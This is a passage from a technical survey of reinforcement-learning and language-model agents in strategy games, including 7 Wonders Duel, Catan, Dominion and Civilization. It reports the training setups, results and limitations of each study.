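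ZeusAI's first value estimates came from 35,000 games among three simple scripts, two of which collected military or science cards. The agent then played about 420,000 games against itself. Even with that start, it took about 100,000 games to learn that science was a workable way to win. Collecting five different science symbols isn't enough to win, so an agent gets little reward for partial progress.

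Between January and April 2024, ZeusAI won 26 of 38 games against three of the best players on the site Board Game Arena. Most of that lead came from a separate series against one of them, which it won 18–6. In the live matches against all three, it won eight games and lost six. These results are good evidence that ZeusAI plays at the level of top players, but they don't establish that it is better than all of them.

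Paolini and colleagues also used self-play to measure the value of early money in 7 Wonders Duel. Moving first is an advantage in the game, and when ZeusAI played against itself, the first player won 66.8% of the time. Each coin the researchers took from the first player or gave to the second changed that win rate by about 2.7 percentage points.

### Terra Mystica: a training run that failed

Terra Mystica should suit AlphaZero even better, because it has no hidden cards and its only randomness is in the setup. Players reshape terrain, construct buildings and compete for bonuses. *Mastering Terra Mystica* (Perez, 2021) simplified the game by using two players instead of up to five and fixing their factions, which determine their terrain and special powers. It also left out the option to trade points for power when a rival builds nearby.

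The network took in the board and both players' resources as 206 layers of a 9-by-26 grid and chose among 2,143 possible outputs. As in AlphaZero, the search ran 800 simulations a move. The table compares the system's average scores after 10,000 training iterations with those of an existing program and good human players online.

| Faction | Perez's program | Existing program | People |
|---|---|---|---|
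| Halflings | 32 | 92 | 133 |
| Engineers | 34 | 77 | 128 |

Each program's scores come from games against itself. Perez's program never played the others, but its scores are so low that it would very likely have lost to them. It seemed to learn to build next to its opponent, but its moves later in the game looked random.

Perez suggests that the program may not have played enough games. If each iteration used one batch of 128 positions, training covered about 1.3 million positions, compared with about 2.9 billion for AlphaZero. A programming error is also possible, since the network barely improved. Either way, the result is very weak evidence of how hard Terra Mystica is.

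### Catan without the trading

In Catan, three or four players settle an island whose hexagonal tiles produce resources according to dice rolls. Roads, settlements and cities each require a different mix of resources, and players can trade with one another for what they lack. No player can see exactly what the others hold.

Driss and Cazenave (2022), in *Deep Catan*, used expert iteration, the general name for AlphaZero's cycle of learning from a search and then searching with what was learned. They kept four players but removed trading between them. The cycle ran twice:

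1. A tree search that finished games with random play produced about 50,000 positions, with estimates of each player's chance of winning. A network learned to predict these estimates.
2. The network replaced the random play in a new search, which played another 1,000 games. A second network learned from the results.

In games with two copies of each program, the second network's side won 231 of 400, or 58%. A separate network that judged individual moves helped the search win 60% of 400 games against ordinary tree search. Both results show some learning, but Driss and Cazenave didn't test against any outside program. They say their Python simulator was too slow for more rounds. They also don't explain how the search dealt with rivals' hidden cards, so it isn't clear how well the method handled them.

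An agent without search had achieved a stronger result two years earlier. Gendre and Kaneko (2020), in *Playing Catan with Cross-dimensional Neural Network*, trained it with a policy gradient on a two-player version of the game, again without trading between players. Their main contribution was a network that handles different kinds of information. Catan requires this because a player has to consider resources, cards and the bank as well as the board, whereas a chess position fits on a grid.

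The network processes the board and these other numbers in two parallel streams that exchange information at every layer. It sends a number to the board stream by filling a whole grid with that number, and sends a grid to the other stream by calculating the grid's average and variance. This worked much better than the usual approach of feeding everything into a network designed for grids.

Gendre and Kaneko also simplified the discard decision. A player who holds too many resource cards when someone rolls a seven has to discard half, which could require 1.6 million outputs. The network instead chooses among 70 combinations of up to four cards to keep, and the program randomly picks any other cards the player keeps.

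After about five weeks of self-play on two graphics processors, the agent won 56.5% of 10,000 games against JSettlers, a hand-written, rule-based program that Catan researchers often use as a baseline. The agent trained against its own past versions, which were replaced one at a time. An otherwise identical agent that trained only against a fixed strong opponent learned to play that opponent but did badly against JSettlers.

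Leaving out trade removes an important part of Catan. Gendre and Kaneko describe two earlier studies that used reinforcement learning to change only how the JSettlers program traded, keeping its other rules. Against three copies of the original program, the modified versions won 49% and 52% of their games, about double the 25% expected of an equal player. These results don't show how well the programs would trade with people, who might refuse deals that JSettlers accepts.

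### Dominion: why agents keep buying money

Each Dominion player starts with a weak deck of ten cards and draws five each turn. Treasure cards provide coins to buy better cards, which go into the deck and turn up later. Action cards have special effects, while victory cards score points but mostly do nothing during play. Each game adds ten kinds of card chosen from more than 350, so players must work out a new economy every time.

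The simplest good strategy, Big Money, is to buy the most expensive treasure available until you can afford Provinces, the best basic victory card. An "engine" instead chains action cards to draw most of the deck every turn. Engines are often stronger, but they work only with the right cards in the right proportions.

Halawi, Sarmasi and colleagues (2024) collected records of more than two million online games of *Dominion* and processed 30,000 of them for other researchers. The full collection is about twice as large as the one AlphaStar learned from, but their own agent learned by self-play. It decided only which cards to gain and followed hand-written rules for playing action cards. Training took about 7,000 games and 45 minutes on one graphics processor.

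The agent won 912 of 1,000 games against Big Money. It also won 575 and drew 62 against Provincial, an older program that evolves a shopping list for each set of cards. But it lost 558 games to a simple engine built from the cards Village and Smithy, although Provincial had won 994 games against that engine. The agent, Provincial and the engine each beat one of the other two and lost to the other, so we can't tell from any single win rate which is best.

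Halawi and colleagues think the agent hadn't been trained on this combination. Against the engine, it bought victory cards too early and even Curses, which subtract points. They expect more training and better inputs to fix this, but didn't test either.

Gerigk and Engels (2023), in *Playing Various Strategies in Dominion with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, examined why agents rarely discover engines for themselves. The Mill and the Guild show the basic problem. Suppose four turns are left, and an agent decides separately whether to buy each card, taking the Mill with probability m and the Guild with probability g. Compared with buying points, it gains on average

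mg − (1 − m)g = g(2m − 1)

points. Buying the Mill more often earns 2g per unit, and buying the Guild more often earns 2m − 1. If both probabilities start at 10%, these come to +0.2 and −0.8. Training quickly drives g towards zero, after which the Mill earns nothing either. The agent ends up buying only points, although the pair would gain one more.

The problem is worse in Dominion, because a plan can require several correct decisions in a row. The Chapel card lets a player permanently remove weak cards from the deck. To benefit, an agent must buy it early, play it at the right time and choose the right cards to remove. An untrained agent removes cards at random, does worse and learns to avoid the Chapel. Mistakes matter much less with the Big Money strategy, where one bad purchase sets a player back only a turn or two.

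Random exploration doesn't easily correct such habits. For example, Gerigk and Engels's ordinary agent bought too many action cards. It sometimes skipped one by chance but usually bought one at the next opportunity, so it never tried to stop buying them altogether. A 2014 program that used Monte Carlo tree search had similar trouble. It also settled on Big Money, because far more sequences of moves lead to a decent Big Money deck than to a working engine.

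To get around this, Gerigk and Engels started three-quarters of training games with decks containing a random share of a ready-made engine. In the example, an agent that starts with a Mill can buy the Guild for 2 coins and get 4 back, so it learns that the Guild is worth a point. Buying the Mill in an ordinary game then becomes worthwhile too, because the agent knows what to do next. This is the same idea as starting StarCraft training with an air force already built.

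The agent learned to build engines, and action cards made up 60% of its final decks. Yet it won only 14% of games against Big Money, compared with 73% for the ordinary agent. An engine program that players wrote for one set of cards won 89% of its games against an improved version of Big Money, so engines aren't inherently that weak.

The training reward may explain part of the gap. To encourage the agent to remove weak cards from its deck, Gerigk and Engels subtracted 60 points for each one left at the end, although players usually score only 20 to 40 points in a game. The agent sometimes removed so much of its money that it could no longer buy anything useful, and it lost about 6% of its games even against a player making random moves.

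Training opponents also mattered. Another agent specialised in rushing the game to an end with cheap victory cards. It won 74% of games against Big Money but only 16.5% against a different rush program. Adding that program to its training raised its win rate against the program to 80.5% but lowered its win rate against Big Money to 49.5%. A larger network might have handled both opponents better, since this one had only about 32,000 weights.

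Temple Gates Games, which publishes a digital version of Dominion, has applied AlphaZero's approach to much more of the full card set. Duringer (2024), who works at the studio, explained in a conference talk that the program's network learns an embedding for each card, so it can recognise features that different cards share, which helps in a game with about a quadrillion possible combinations of cards. According to Gerigk and Engels, players generally consider the program stronger than the hand-written one in the other commercial version, but as of 2023 nobody had measured its strength rigorously. It may well be the best Dominion program, but we can't infer from its reputation how it would do against expert players.

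### The same method on seven games

In *PyTAG*, Balla, Long and colleagues (2024) ran PPO with self-play on seven tabletop games to see how well a standard method performs without much tuning. Each agent trained for a million decisions on an ordinary processor, playing against its own ten most recent saved versions. They tested the agents against a random player, a player that looks one move ahead, and a general Monte Carlo tree search. Except where noted, agents in the table learned only from final results.

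| Two-player game | Wins against random | Wins against one-move search | Wins against tree search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noughts and crosses | 100% | 100% | 5% |
| Stratego | 91% | 95% | 88% |
| Diamant | 72% | 99% | 26% |
| Love Letter | 80% | 22% | 17% |
| Exploding Kittens | 51% | 49% | 31% |
| Sushi Go! | 53% | 64% | 0% |
| Sushi Go!, rewarded for score | 81% | 88% | 1% |
| Dots and Boxes | 23% | 0% | 0% |
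| Dots and Boxes, rewarded for score | 100% | 0% | 0% |

The 5% in noughts and crosses is better than it looks, because about 90% of those games were draws. The agent's 88% win rate in Stratego is more misleading, because it mostly reflects how badly this general search copes with hidden pieces and a long list of moves. A million decisions amount to perhaps a few thousand games of Stratego, whereas Ataraxos needed 163 million games to beat the best human player.

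Some of the failures also reflect the setup more than the game. In Dots and Boxes, players draw lines on a grid and score by completing squares, but the network received the lines as a plain list that didn't show which ones were next to each other. In Sushi Go!, players pass their hands around the table, so memory helps, but the agent saw only the current position. Rewarding the agent for its score helped in both games but hurt in Diamant, where players have to risk treasure they haven't yet banked.

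Adding players sometimes made learning much harder. In Love Letter, the agent's win rate against random players fell from 80% with two players to 28% with four, hardly better than the 25% expected by chance. In Sushi Go! with the score as reward, it fell only from 81% to 76%, although the win rate expected by chance halves. When Balla and colleagues trained for 2.5 million decisions instead of one million, most results hardly changed, but successful game programs train on far more.

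### Language models that rewrite their own strategy

*Agents of Change* (Belle, Barnes and colleagues, 2025) had language models improve their Catan play between games, without training a network. GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 and Mistral Large played a two-player version against AlphaBeta, a program that looks two moves ahead and judges positions with hand-written rules.

In the more successful setup, one copy of the model played while another studied the games, searched the web and rewrote the player's instructions. It did this ten times, testing each version in five games on a small map. The highest-scoring version then played ten games on the full map.

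With Claude 3.7, the average score rose from 3.7 points with basic instructions to 7.2 with rewritten ones. GPT-4o improved from 3.6 to 4.4, and Mistral Large from 3.6 to 3.7. Claude's rewritten instructions included detailed plans for settlements, resources and responses to the opponent, whereas Mistral's changed little from one version to the next. Even so, the Claude and GPT-4o players each won only one game in ten, and the Mistral player won none.

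In the other setup, a team of language-model agents wrote the player's code, starting from an almost empty file. The results are hard to interpret because the paper reports conflicting scores for the Claude version. The main table lists 2.8 points, only slightly more than the 2.3 for random play, while the appendix lists 6.1 points and one win in ten.

Ten games are too few to measure small improvements, and these models are far behind current ones. AutoTavern also used language models to write code, but that code included a fast simulator and a training program. Its Battlegrounds player could therefore learn from far more games than a language model could play and review on its own.

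### How much effort went into these games

The table sets the training behind several of these programs beside that of two agents that beat the best human players.

| Program | Training | Main opponents in tests |
|---|---|---|
| Driss and Cazenave, Catan | About 2,000 games | Its own variants |
| Halawi and colleagues, Dominion | 7,000 games, 45 minutes on one graphics processor | Older programs |
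| Gerigk and Engels, Dominion | About a day on one graphics processor | Simple scripts |
| Gendre and Kaneko, Catan | Five weeks on two graphics processors | JSettlers |
| Paolini and colleagues, 7 Wonders Duel | 420,000 games | Three top players |
| Straka and colleagues, Generals.io | Seven days on four graphics processors | Public ladder and top players |
| Ataraxos, Stratego | 163 million games | World champion |

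Most of the weak results come from small experiments, so they can't show that economic games are beyond current methods. ZeusAI is evidence that current methods can handle them, at least with two players and no private cards. Two-player Terra Mystica meets both conditions, so Perez's result is most likely due to lack of effort or a technical fault.

Processor time is at most part of the explanation. Gendre and Kaneko's Catan agent used 70 processor-days, compared with 28 for the Generals.io agent, though its processors were consumer graphics cards from 2017. It processed about 1.9 billion moves, or roughly 600 a second. The Generals.io simulator runs on the graphics processor itself and can run more than 40 million turns a second. That figure excludes the time the network needs, but training can still be much faster with this design.

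Extra speed may not solve one difficulty in Dominion. More games give an agent more chances to stumble on an engine, but an agent that has already learned to avoid the necessary cards may stop trying them. The slow discovery of the science strategy in 7 Wonders Duel suggests that enough self-play can sometimes overcome this. Nobody has reported a similarly long run that uses Gerigk and Engels's starting decks and rewards only winning.

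Better tests would help too, since none of the Catan, Dominion or Terra Mystica experiments in this comparison included matches against strong human players. The choice of score can also change which program ranks first. In Exploding Kittens, Ananda Kumar found that one agent won the most games and another beat the most opponents. This choice would matter in Dominion, where Halawi and colleagues' programs beat one another in a cycle.

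*TAG* (Gaina, Goodman and Perez-Liebana, 2021) introduced a research version of Terraforming Mars, a game in which companies compete to make the planet habitable, with some basic computer players. In July 2026, *Early version of an AI you can practice TFM against* (AReallyGoodName123, 2026) invited Board Game Arena users to play two-player games against a new program. Players in the thread soon found mistakes that come from misjudging when an investment is no longer worthwhile. In one game, the program sold a useful card near the end for money it couldn't spend, and finished with 63 units of unused heat. These are individual complaints about an early version, so they don't show how strong the program is overall.

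Full Catan, with four players who trade, is the hardest case to judge because none of these agents learned to play all of it. A search would have to cover what to offer, who might accept and how the deal would help each rival. Faster simulators would make more training possible, but agents that learned to trade only with copies of themselves might still learn habits that people don't share, as DORA did in Diplomacy.

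## Civilization: many systems and hundreds of turns

In Civilization, a series of turn-based computer games, each player leads a people from their first settlers to the space age. A full game combines most of the difficulties of the earlier cases: an economy to build, a map that starts out hidden, several rivals who may trade or attack, and a result that comes only after hundreds of turns. In the main studies, agents play only against the games' built-in computer players, and so far no agent has clearly outplayed these over full games.

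### Systems that share the same cities

Each city's citizens work the surrounding land for food, production and trade, and the city spends its production on one thing at a time. It might build settlers to found another city, a granary to support its own growth, or soldiers to protect both cities. Research unlocks new buildings and units, and players can also acquire technologies through diplomacy. A player who builds too few soldiers may lose cities to a neighbour, but building too many slows progress in everything else.

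*Terra Nova* (McInroe, 2025) describes a research version of Civilization V in which decisions affect the game over very different timescales. Improving a piece of land helps at once, a building may take 20 turns to finish, and a city's location can matter hundreds of turns later. As with the Mill in the economic games, an investment is worthwhile only if enough of the game is left.

Terra Nova has six players and four ways to win:

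- **Science:** build every part of a spaceship.
- **Domination:** capture every rival's capital.
- **Culture:** produce more tourism than each rival has produced culture over the whole game.
- **Diplomacy:** win 12 votes in the World Congress, which meets every 30 turns.

Progress towards one type of victory helps little with the others, so switching late wastes much of the earlier work. A player also has to guess which victory each rival is pursuing. Most of the map is unexplored at first, and rival units are visible only near the player's own units and cities.

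The number of choices grows throughout the game. *CivRealm* (Qi, Chen and colleagues, 2024) estimates this number for Freeciv, an open-source game modelled on Civilization. On the fifth turn, a player has about 10⁴ possible combinations of orders. With 100 units and 50 cities, the player has at least 10¹⁶⁶, not counting research, taxes and diplomacy.

### Too slow for AlphaZero's loop

If a full game of Civilization took a program just one minute, playing as many games as Ataraxos needed for Stratego (163 million) would take one machine about 310 years. Tree search adds to this time because it runs the simulator many times for every real move.

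Earlier researchers simplified the problem. McInroe describes a 2010 program for Civilization IV that learned only when to switch among four ready-made styles of play. A 2011 program for Civilization II combined Monte Carlo tree search with advice from the game's manual, but allowed only one way to win.

CivRealm, a system that connects agents to Freeciv, let researchers try reinforcement learning on the whole game. Qi and colleagues trained an agent with PPO and a network based on AlphaStar's. They also gave it small practice games, each with a single task, such as winning a battle or developing a city. It succeeded about 90% of the time in a few development tasks but did much worse when rewards came late.

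In full games, the agent trained for just over two million steps, using eight copies of the game at once. Each order to a unit or city counts as a step. A player with 100 units and 50 cities could use 150 steps per turn, so two million steps would cover only about 13,000 such turns. The agent learned to raise its score by producing units. It didn't learn to found more cities, which lowers the score at first but leads to much faster growth later.

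Qi and colleagues also tested two agents built on GPT-3.5, now a very old language model. BaseLang controlled each unit separately, while Mastaba added an adviser that watched the whole empire. Mastaba had settled more land by turn 113 than BaseLang had by turn 210. But Freeciv sends pirates against players whose scores pass a certain level, and Mastaba couldn't defend its larger empire against them.

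McInroe wrote Terra Nova to address the speed problem by running many games in parallel on the processors used for training, as the Generals.io simulator does. It comes with 10,000 maps and a starter network that splits each turn into about 450 smaller choices. McInroe doesn't report any results from trained agents, so it isn't yet clear how much this design helps.

### When the higher score is the worse position

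The running score displayed in Civilization games can reward an agent for the wrong choices, although it seems to solve the problem of sparse rewards that appeared in StarCraft II and Dota 2.

Suppose the score counts only citizens, and two players have six each. One keeps all six in a single city, while the other uses up two to found a second city. If each city then gains a citizen every ten turns, the first player leads 7–6 after ten turns but trails 10–12 after 40. An agent rewarded for its score after ten turns would learn not to found the second city.

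*Rome Wasn't Built in One Turn* (Liu, Che and colleagues, 2026) defines a scoreboard trap as a pair of positions in which the one with the higher current score leads to the worse outcome. To find such pairs in Freeciv, the researchers compared positions from different games, at most ten turns apart. The game's built-in programs played each position to the end eight times, and the researchers averaged the final scores. They kept only pairs with a clear difference between the averages.

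They made similar measurements in seven other games, using a simple measure of who is ahead as the current score.

| Game | Current score | Pairs that are traps |
|---|---|---|
| Backgammon | Lead in the race | 8% |
| Catan | Visible victory points | 14% |
| Chess | Value of the pieces | 16% |
| Hearts | Penalty points | 18% |
| Freeciv, default rules | In-game score | 26% |
| 2048, a single-player puzzle | Score | 31% |
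| Go, 9×9 | Area | 39% |
| Othello | Lead in discs | 68% |

In Othello, choosing the position with the smaller lead would be right 68% of the time. These rates depend partly on who finishes the games. In Go, for example, the players used a weak tree search and made a random move 10% of the time. Stronger players might turn some traps into ordinary pairs, or some ordinary pairs into traps.

In Freeciv, 55% of pairs from the first tenth of the game were traps, compared with 8% in the last tenth. Differences between maps can't explain the whole effect. When Liu and colleagues compared games that began from the same saved position, at the same turn, traps still made up about 20% of pairs up to turn 69.

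### Language models follow the scoreboard

Liu and colleagues then asked language models which of two Freeciv positions would end better. The models received every player's score and a description of one player's gold, technologies, cities and units. Five frontier models, including GPT-6 Astra, and one small open model chose correctly in only 26% to 34% of trap pairs, compared with 77% to 82% of other pairs. Warning the frontier models that scores can mislead raised their accuracy on trap pairs to at most 38%.

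Always picking the higher score is a more useful baseline than random guessing, which would get half of the trap pairs right. This rule gets every trap wrong and every other pair right, so if 26% of pairs are traps, it is right 74% of the time overall. GPT-6 Astra, the best model on traps, would be right about 70% of the time, so its extra analysis would make it slightly less accurate than this rule.

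The researchers trained their own judge, CivTelescope, from a small language model, Qwen2.5-7B, on 10,800 pairs labelled with the results of finished games. It got 77.5% of traps and 87.8% of other pairs right, or about 85% overall. In a smaller experiment, a judge trained on the results of finished games got 61% of traps right, while one trained on GPT-5.6 Sol's opinions about the same pairs got 39%.

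CivTelescope uses the visible scores but doesn't depend on them entirely. It got 69% of traps right with the scores hidden, and 11% with only the scores visible. Its accuracy on traps fell to 59% when it was transferred to an older set of Freeciv rules.

Liu and colleagues also trained a version that predicted each position's final score directly, as a value network does. It got 52% of traps right, compared with 69% for CivTelescope on the same pairs. It learned from only 2,583 positions, so this doesn't show that ordinary value networks would fail with more data. On the older rules, the two got about equally many traps right.

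### From finished games to rewards

The full method trains another small language model, Qwen3-8B, to play 120-turn games of Freeciv:

1. **Save** positions from earlier games.
2. **Branch** by starting several copies of a position with different random events.
3. **Replay** each copy to turn 120 and average the final scores.
4. **Train the judge** on pairs of positions, with the higher average as the right answer. The training data also includes some of the agent's own games.
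5. **Turn its preferences into rewards** by comparing each new position with four reference positions whose final scores are known.
6. **Train the agent from late positions back to the start.** It begins with 20 turns left, then 40, 80 and finally all 120.

As an example of step 5, suppose the four reference positions ended with 10, 20, 30 and 40 points. If the judge gives the new position an average 50% chance of ending better than these, its estimated final score is 25, halfway up the list. If a decision raises that average to two-thirds, the estimate becomes 30 and the agent receives a reward of 5. The researchers regularly replace the reference positions with newer ones as the agent improves.

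GAE uses these rewards with λ set to 0.9. At the end of the game, the real score corrects the judge's last estimate, but this correction is weighted at only about 1.5% for a decision made 40 steps earlier, so the training signal for early decisions comes almost entirely from the judge.

Starting late gives the agent short games first, as placing the generals close together did in Generals.io. Each phase continues from the network the previous phase produced. The four phases use only 3,072 games in total, with 12 rounds of 64 games in each.

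The table shows how many points each kind of reward added to the agent's average final score in each phase, averaged over three training runs.

| Reward | 20 turns left | 40 turns left | 80 turns left | Full game |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Final score only | 0.53 | 7.11 | 5.04 | 2.87 |
| Scoreboard | 2.72 | 3.68 | 0.83 | 4.87 |
| Judge | 0.62 | 3.61 | 8.94 | 2.77 |
| Scoreboard, then judge | – | – | – | 5.21 |
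| Final score, then judge | – | – | – | 5.15 |

In the phase that begins at turn 40, with 80 turns left, the judge produced a gain 77% larger than the next best. At that point, traps are still common and the judge can already distinguish many positions. But part of the larger gain may be catching up, because each agent continued from its own previous phase, in which the judge had produced only about half the gain that the final score had.

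The judge did poorly as the only reward for full games because it could hardly rank early positions. Between turns 10 and 29, the correlation between its ranking and the final results was about 0.1, compared with 0.35 for the scoreboard. The mixed rewards therefore give the judge a weight that depends on the turn, u:

w = 1 / (1 + e^(−(u − 35)/5))

The weight is 12% at turn 25, 50% at turn 35 and 88% at turn 45. Using the judge first and the final score later gained only 1.76 points.

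The mixed rewards produced the largest gains in the last phase, but not a clearly stronger player. The better of the two mixed-reward agents finished with an average score of 23.35, compared with 23.29 for the scoreboard agent and 23.21 for the agent trained only on final scores. Subtracting each agent's gain from its average suggests that the final-score agent started the last phase about two points ahead. The judge is clearly better at recognising traps, but these results don't show that using it leads to better play over a full game.

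The benefit of training itself is much clearer. The untrained model averaged 7.4 points and lost its whole civilization in 30% of games. The trained agents averaged 21 to 23 points and lost theirs in 4% to 10%. All of them faced three built-in programs at a fixed difficulty, so the agents may have learned habits that work only against those opponents. The built-in programs also played out many of the games used to train the judge to value positions. The agents were trained for a high score, which isn't the same as winning.

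### Twenty-three games of Civilization VI

In *CivBench*, Andrews, Wilkinson and colleagues (2026) had general language models play full games of Civilization VI, which has six ways to win and can last more than 300 turns. The models used 76 tools to request information and give orders. Unlike a person looking at the screen, a model received only the information it requested.

The models won 3 of 23 games against the built-in players. All three wins were science victories on the map where they played 19 games. They lost all four games on the other map, where only a military victory was possible.

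The models were advised to check every 20 turns whether a rival was about to win, but they checked only every 30 to 75 turns. In all 20 defeats, a check at least 20 turns before the end would have revealed the threat. In eight of them, the model did not check at all during the last 20 turns. More checks might not have saved these games, since the model would also have needed a way to stop the rival.

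The models also wrote down plans for the next few turns, such as founding a second city. Andrews and colleagues looked at 142 of these plans and gave half credit for partly completed ones. Each model carried out between 48% and 66% of its plans within ten turns. Allowing 20 turns raised the overall figure only from 58% to 63%. The models may have abandoned some plans for good reasons, and this measure can't distinguish those from plans they forgot.

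This pilot is too small to rank the models. Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4 each played six to eight games, and Kimi-K2.5 played one. GPT-5.4 lost all eight of its games, but a model with the study's average win rate of 13% would lose eight in a row about a third of the time. Scores varied about as much between one model's games as between models. A larger study would be expensive, because each game cost $31 to $229 in model fees and took two to eight hours. All four models now have successors, so the results don't show what the best current models can do.

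### A language model in charge of strategy

Midway through a game of Civilization V, a player may have ten cities and 50 units, and asking a language model about each one is slow and expensive. In *Vox Deorum*, Chen, Cheng and colleagues (2025) instead gave the model only the large decisions. It chose which type of victory to pursue, what to research, which policies to adopt and how aggressive or friendly to be. The game's own program then moved the units and ran the cities. For example, if the model chose a strategy meant for an empire that was losing money, the program became more likely to construct buildings that earn money and less likely to expand the army.

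The researchers ran 2,327 full four-player games on very small maps, using a community-made version of the game with stronger computer opponents. In each one, either a language model or the game's usual strategy code directed the first player.

| Strategy chosen by | Games | Survival rate | Difference in win rate | Strategy changes per 100 turns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Built-in program | 919 | 97.3% | – | 51.6 |
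| GPT-OSS-120B | 983 | 97.5% | −2.7 points | 34.0 |
| GLM-4.6 | 425 | 97.6% | −1.6 points | 13.9 |

Neither difference in win rate was statistically significant. For GPT-OSS-120B, the data were consistent with anything from a disadvantage of about six percentage points to an advantage of about one. Its choices did affect how games went, as shown by its wins being much more likely to come from conquest. A game with this model cost about $0.86.

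This is good evidence that a language model can direct a full game cheaply without making the player noticeably worse. It is weaker evidence of strategic skill, because every player had the same code handling its units and cities. Chen and colleagues didn't test a player that chose its strategies at random, so it isn't clear how much good strategy adds. They also saw the models choose a strategy meant for winning wars while losing, or spend too much on wars with distant enemies.

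The model had little control over diplomacy. It could change the player's general attitude towards others, but couldn't itself declare war or propose a treaty. *Digital Player* (2025) explores diplomacy by connecting Unciv, an open-source remake of Civilization V, to chatbots on Discord that speak for the computer-run civilizations.

Jin, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *SAGA*, divided the work among several copies of one language model. Their aim was to stop emergencies from taking over the whole plan. When a single model plans everything at once, an approaching army can lead it to stop building granaries and markets as well as to raise soldiers. SAGA works as follows:

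1. Ordinary code turns map coordinates into short sentences about what is nearby, how far away it is and in which direction.
2. Every six turns, or in an emergency, the language model reviews its progress and sets goals, such as producing three settlers and two granaries within ten turns.
3. Each turn, a planner reads a short summary, looks up any details it needs and writes separate plans for cities, civilian units, the army and the government. Research and diplomacy follow the longer-term goals.
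4. Specialist controllers, which are further calls to the same model, choose actions for each city, unit or area of policy. Code checks that the actions are legal.

Jin and colleagues tested SAGA in ten CivRealm games of up to 150 turns against two built-in players. It averaged 60.7 points, compared with 47.8 for the next best of five other language-model designs, all using the same model. With so few games, its leads over the two next-best designs could be due to chance. The difference in city development was clearer. SAGA ended with an average of 16.3 buildings, and no other design averaged more than 7.5.

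Removing parts of the system lowered its score. It averaged 30.9 points without the ability to look up details, and about 45 without the map descriptions or the regular goals. The version without goals had a slightly stronger army than the full system but fewer than half as many technologies, which supports the idea that goals help the system keep up long-term work despite short-term demands.

SAGA can also write a review after each game and use it to set goals for the next. On one map, its score rose from 57 to 90 over five games. Two rival designs improved more with the same kind of review, from 31 to 81 and from 35 to 80. Much of this gain therefore comes from the reviews rather than from SAGA's way of dividing the work.

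Liu and colleagues later rebuilt SAGA with the much smaller Qwen3-8B. This version scored highest among the untrained designs they tested, but 42% of its decisions were illegal, and it averaged 13.2 points, compared with 21 to 23 for their trained agents. Jin and colleagues suggest using reinforcement learning to train small networks for the routine control of cities and units, while the language model continues to make the strategic decisions. Chen and colleagues propose a similar combination for Vox Deorum, but neither group has tested its proposal.
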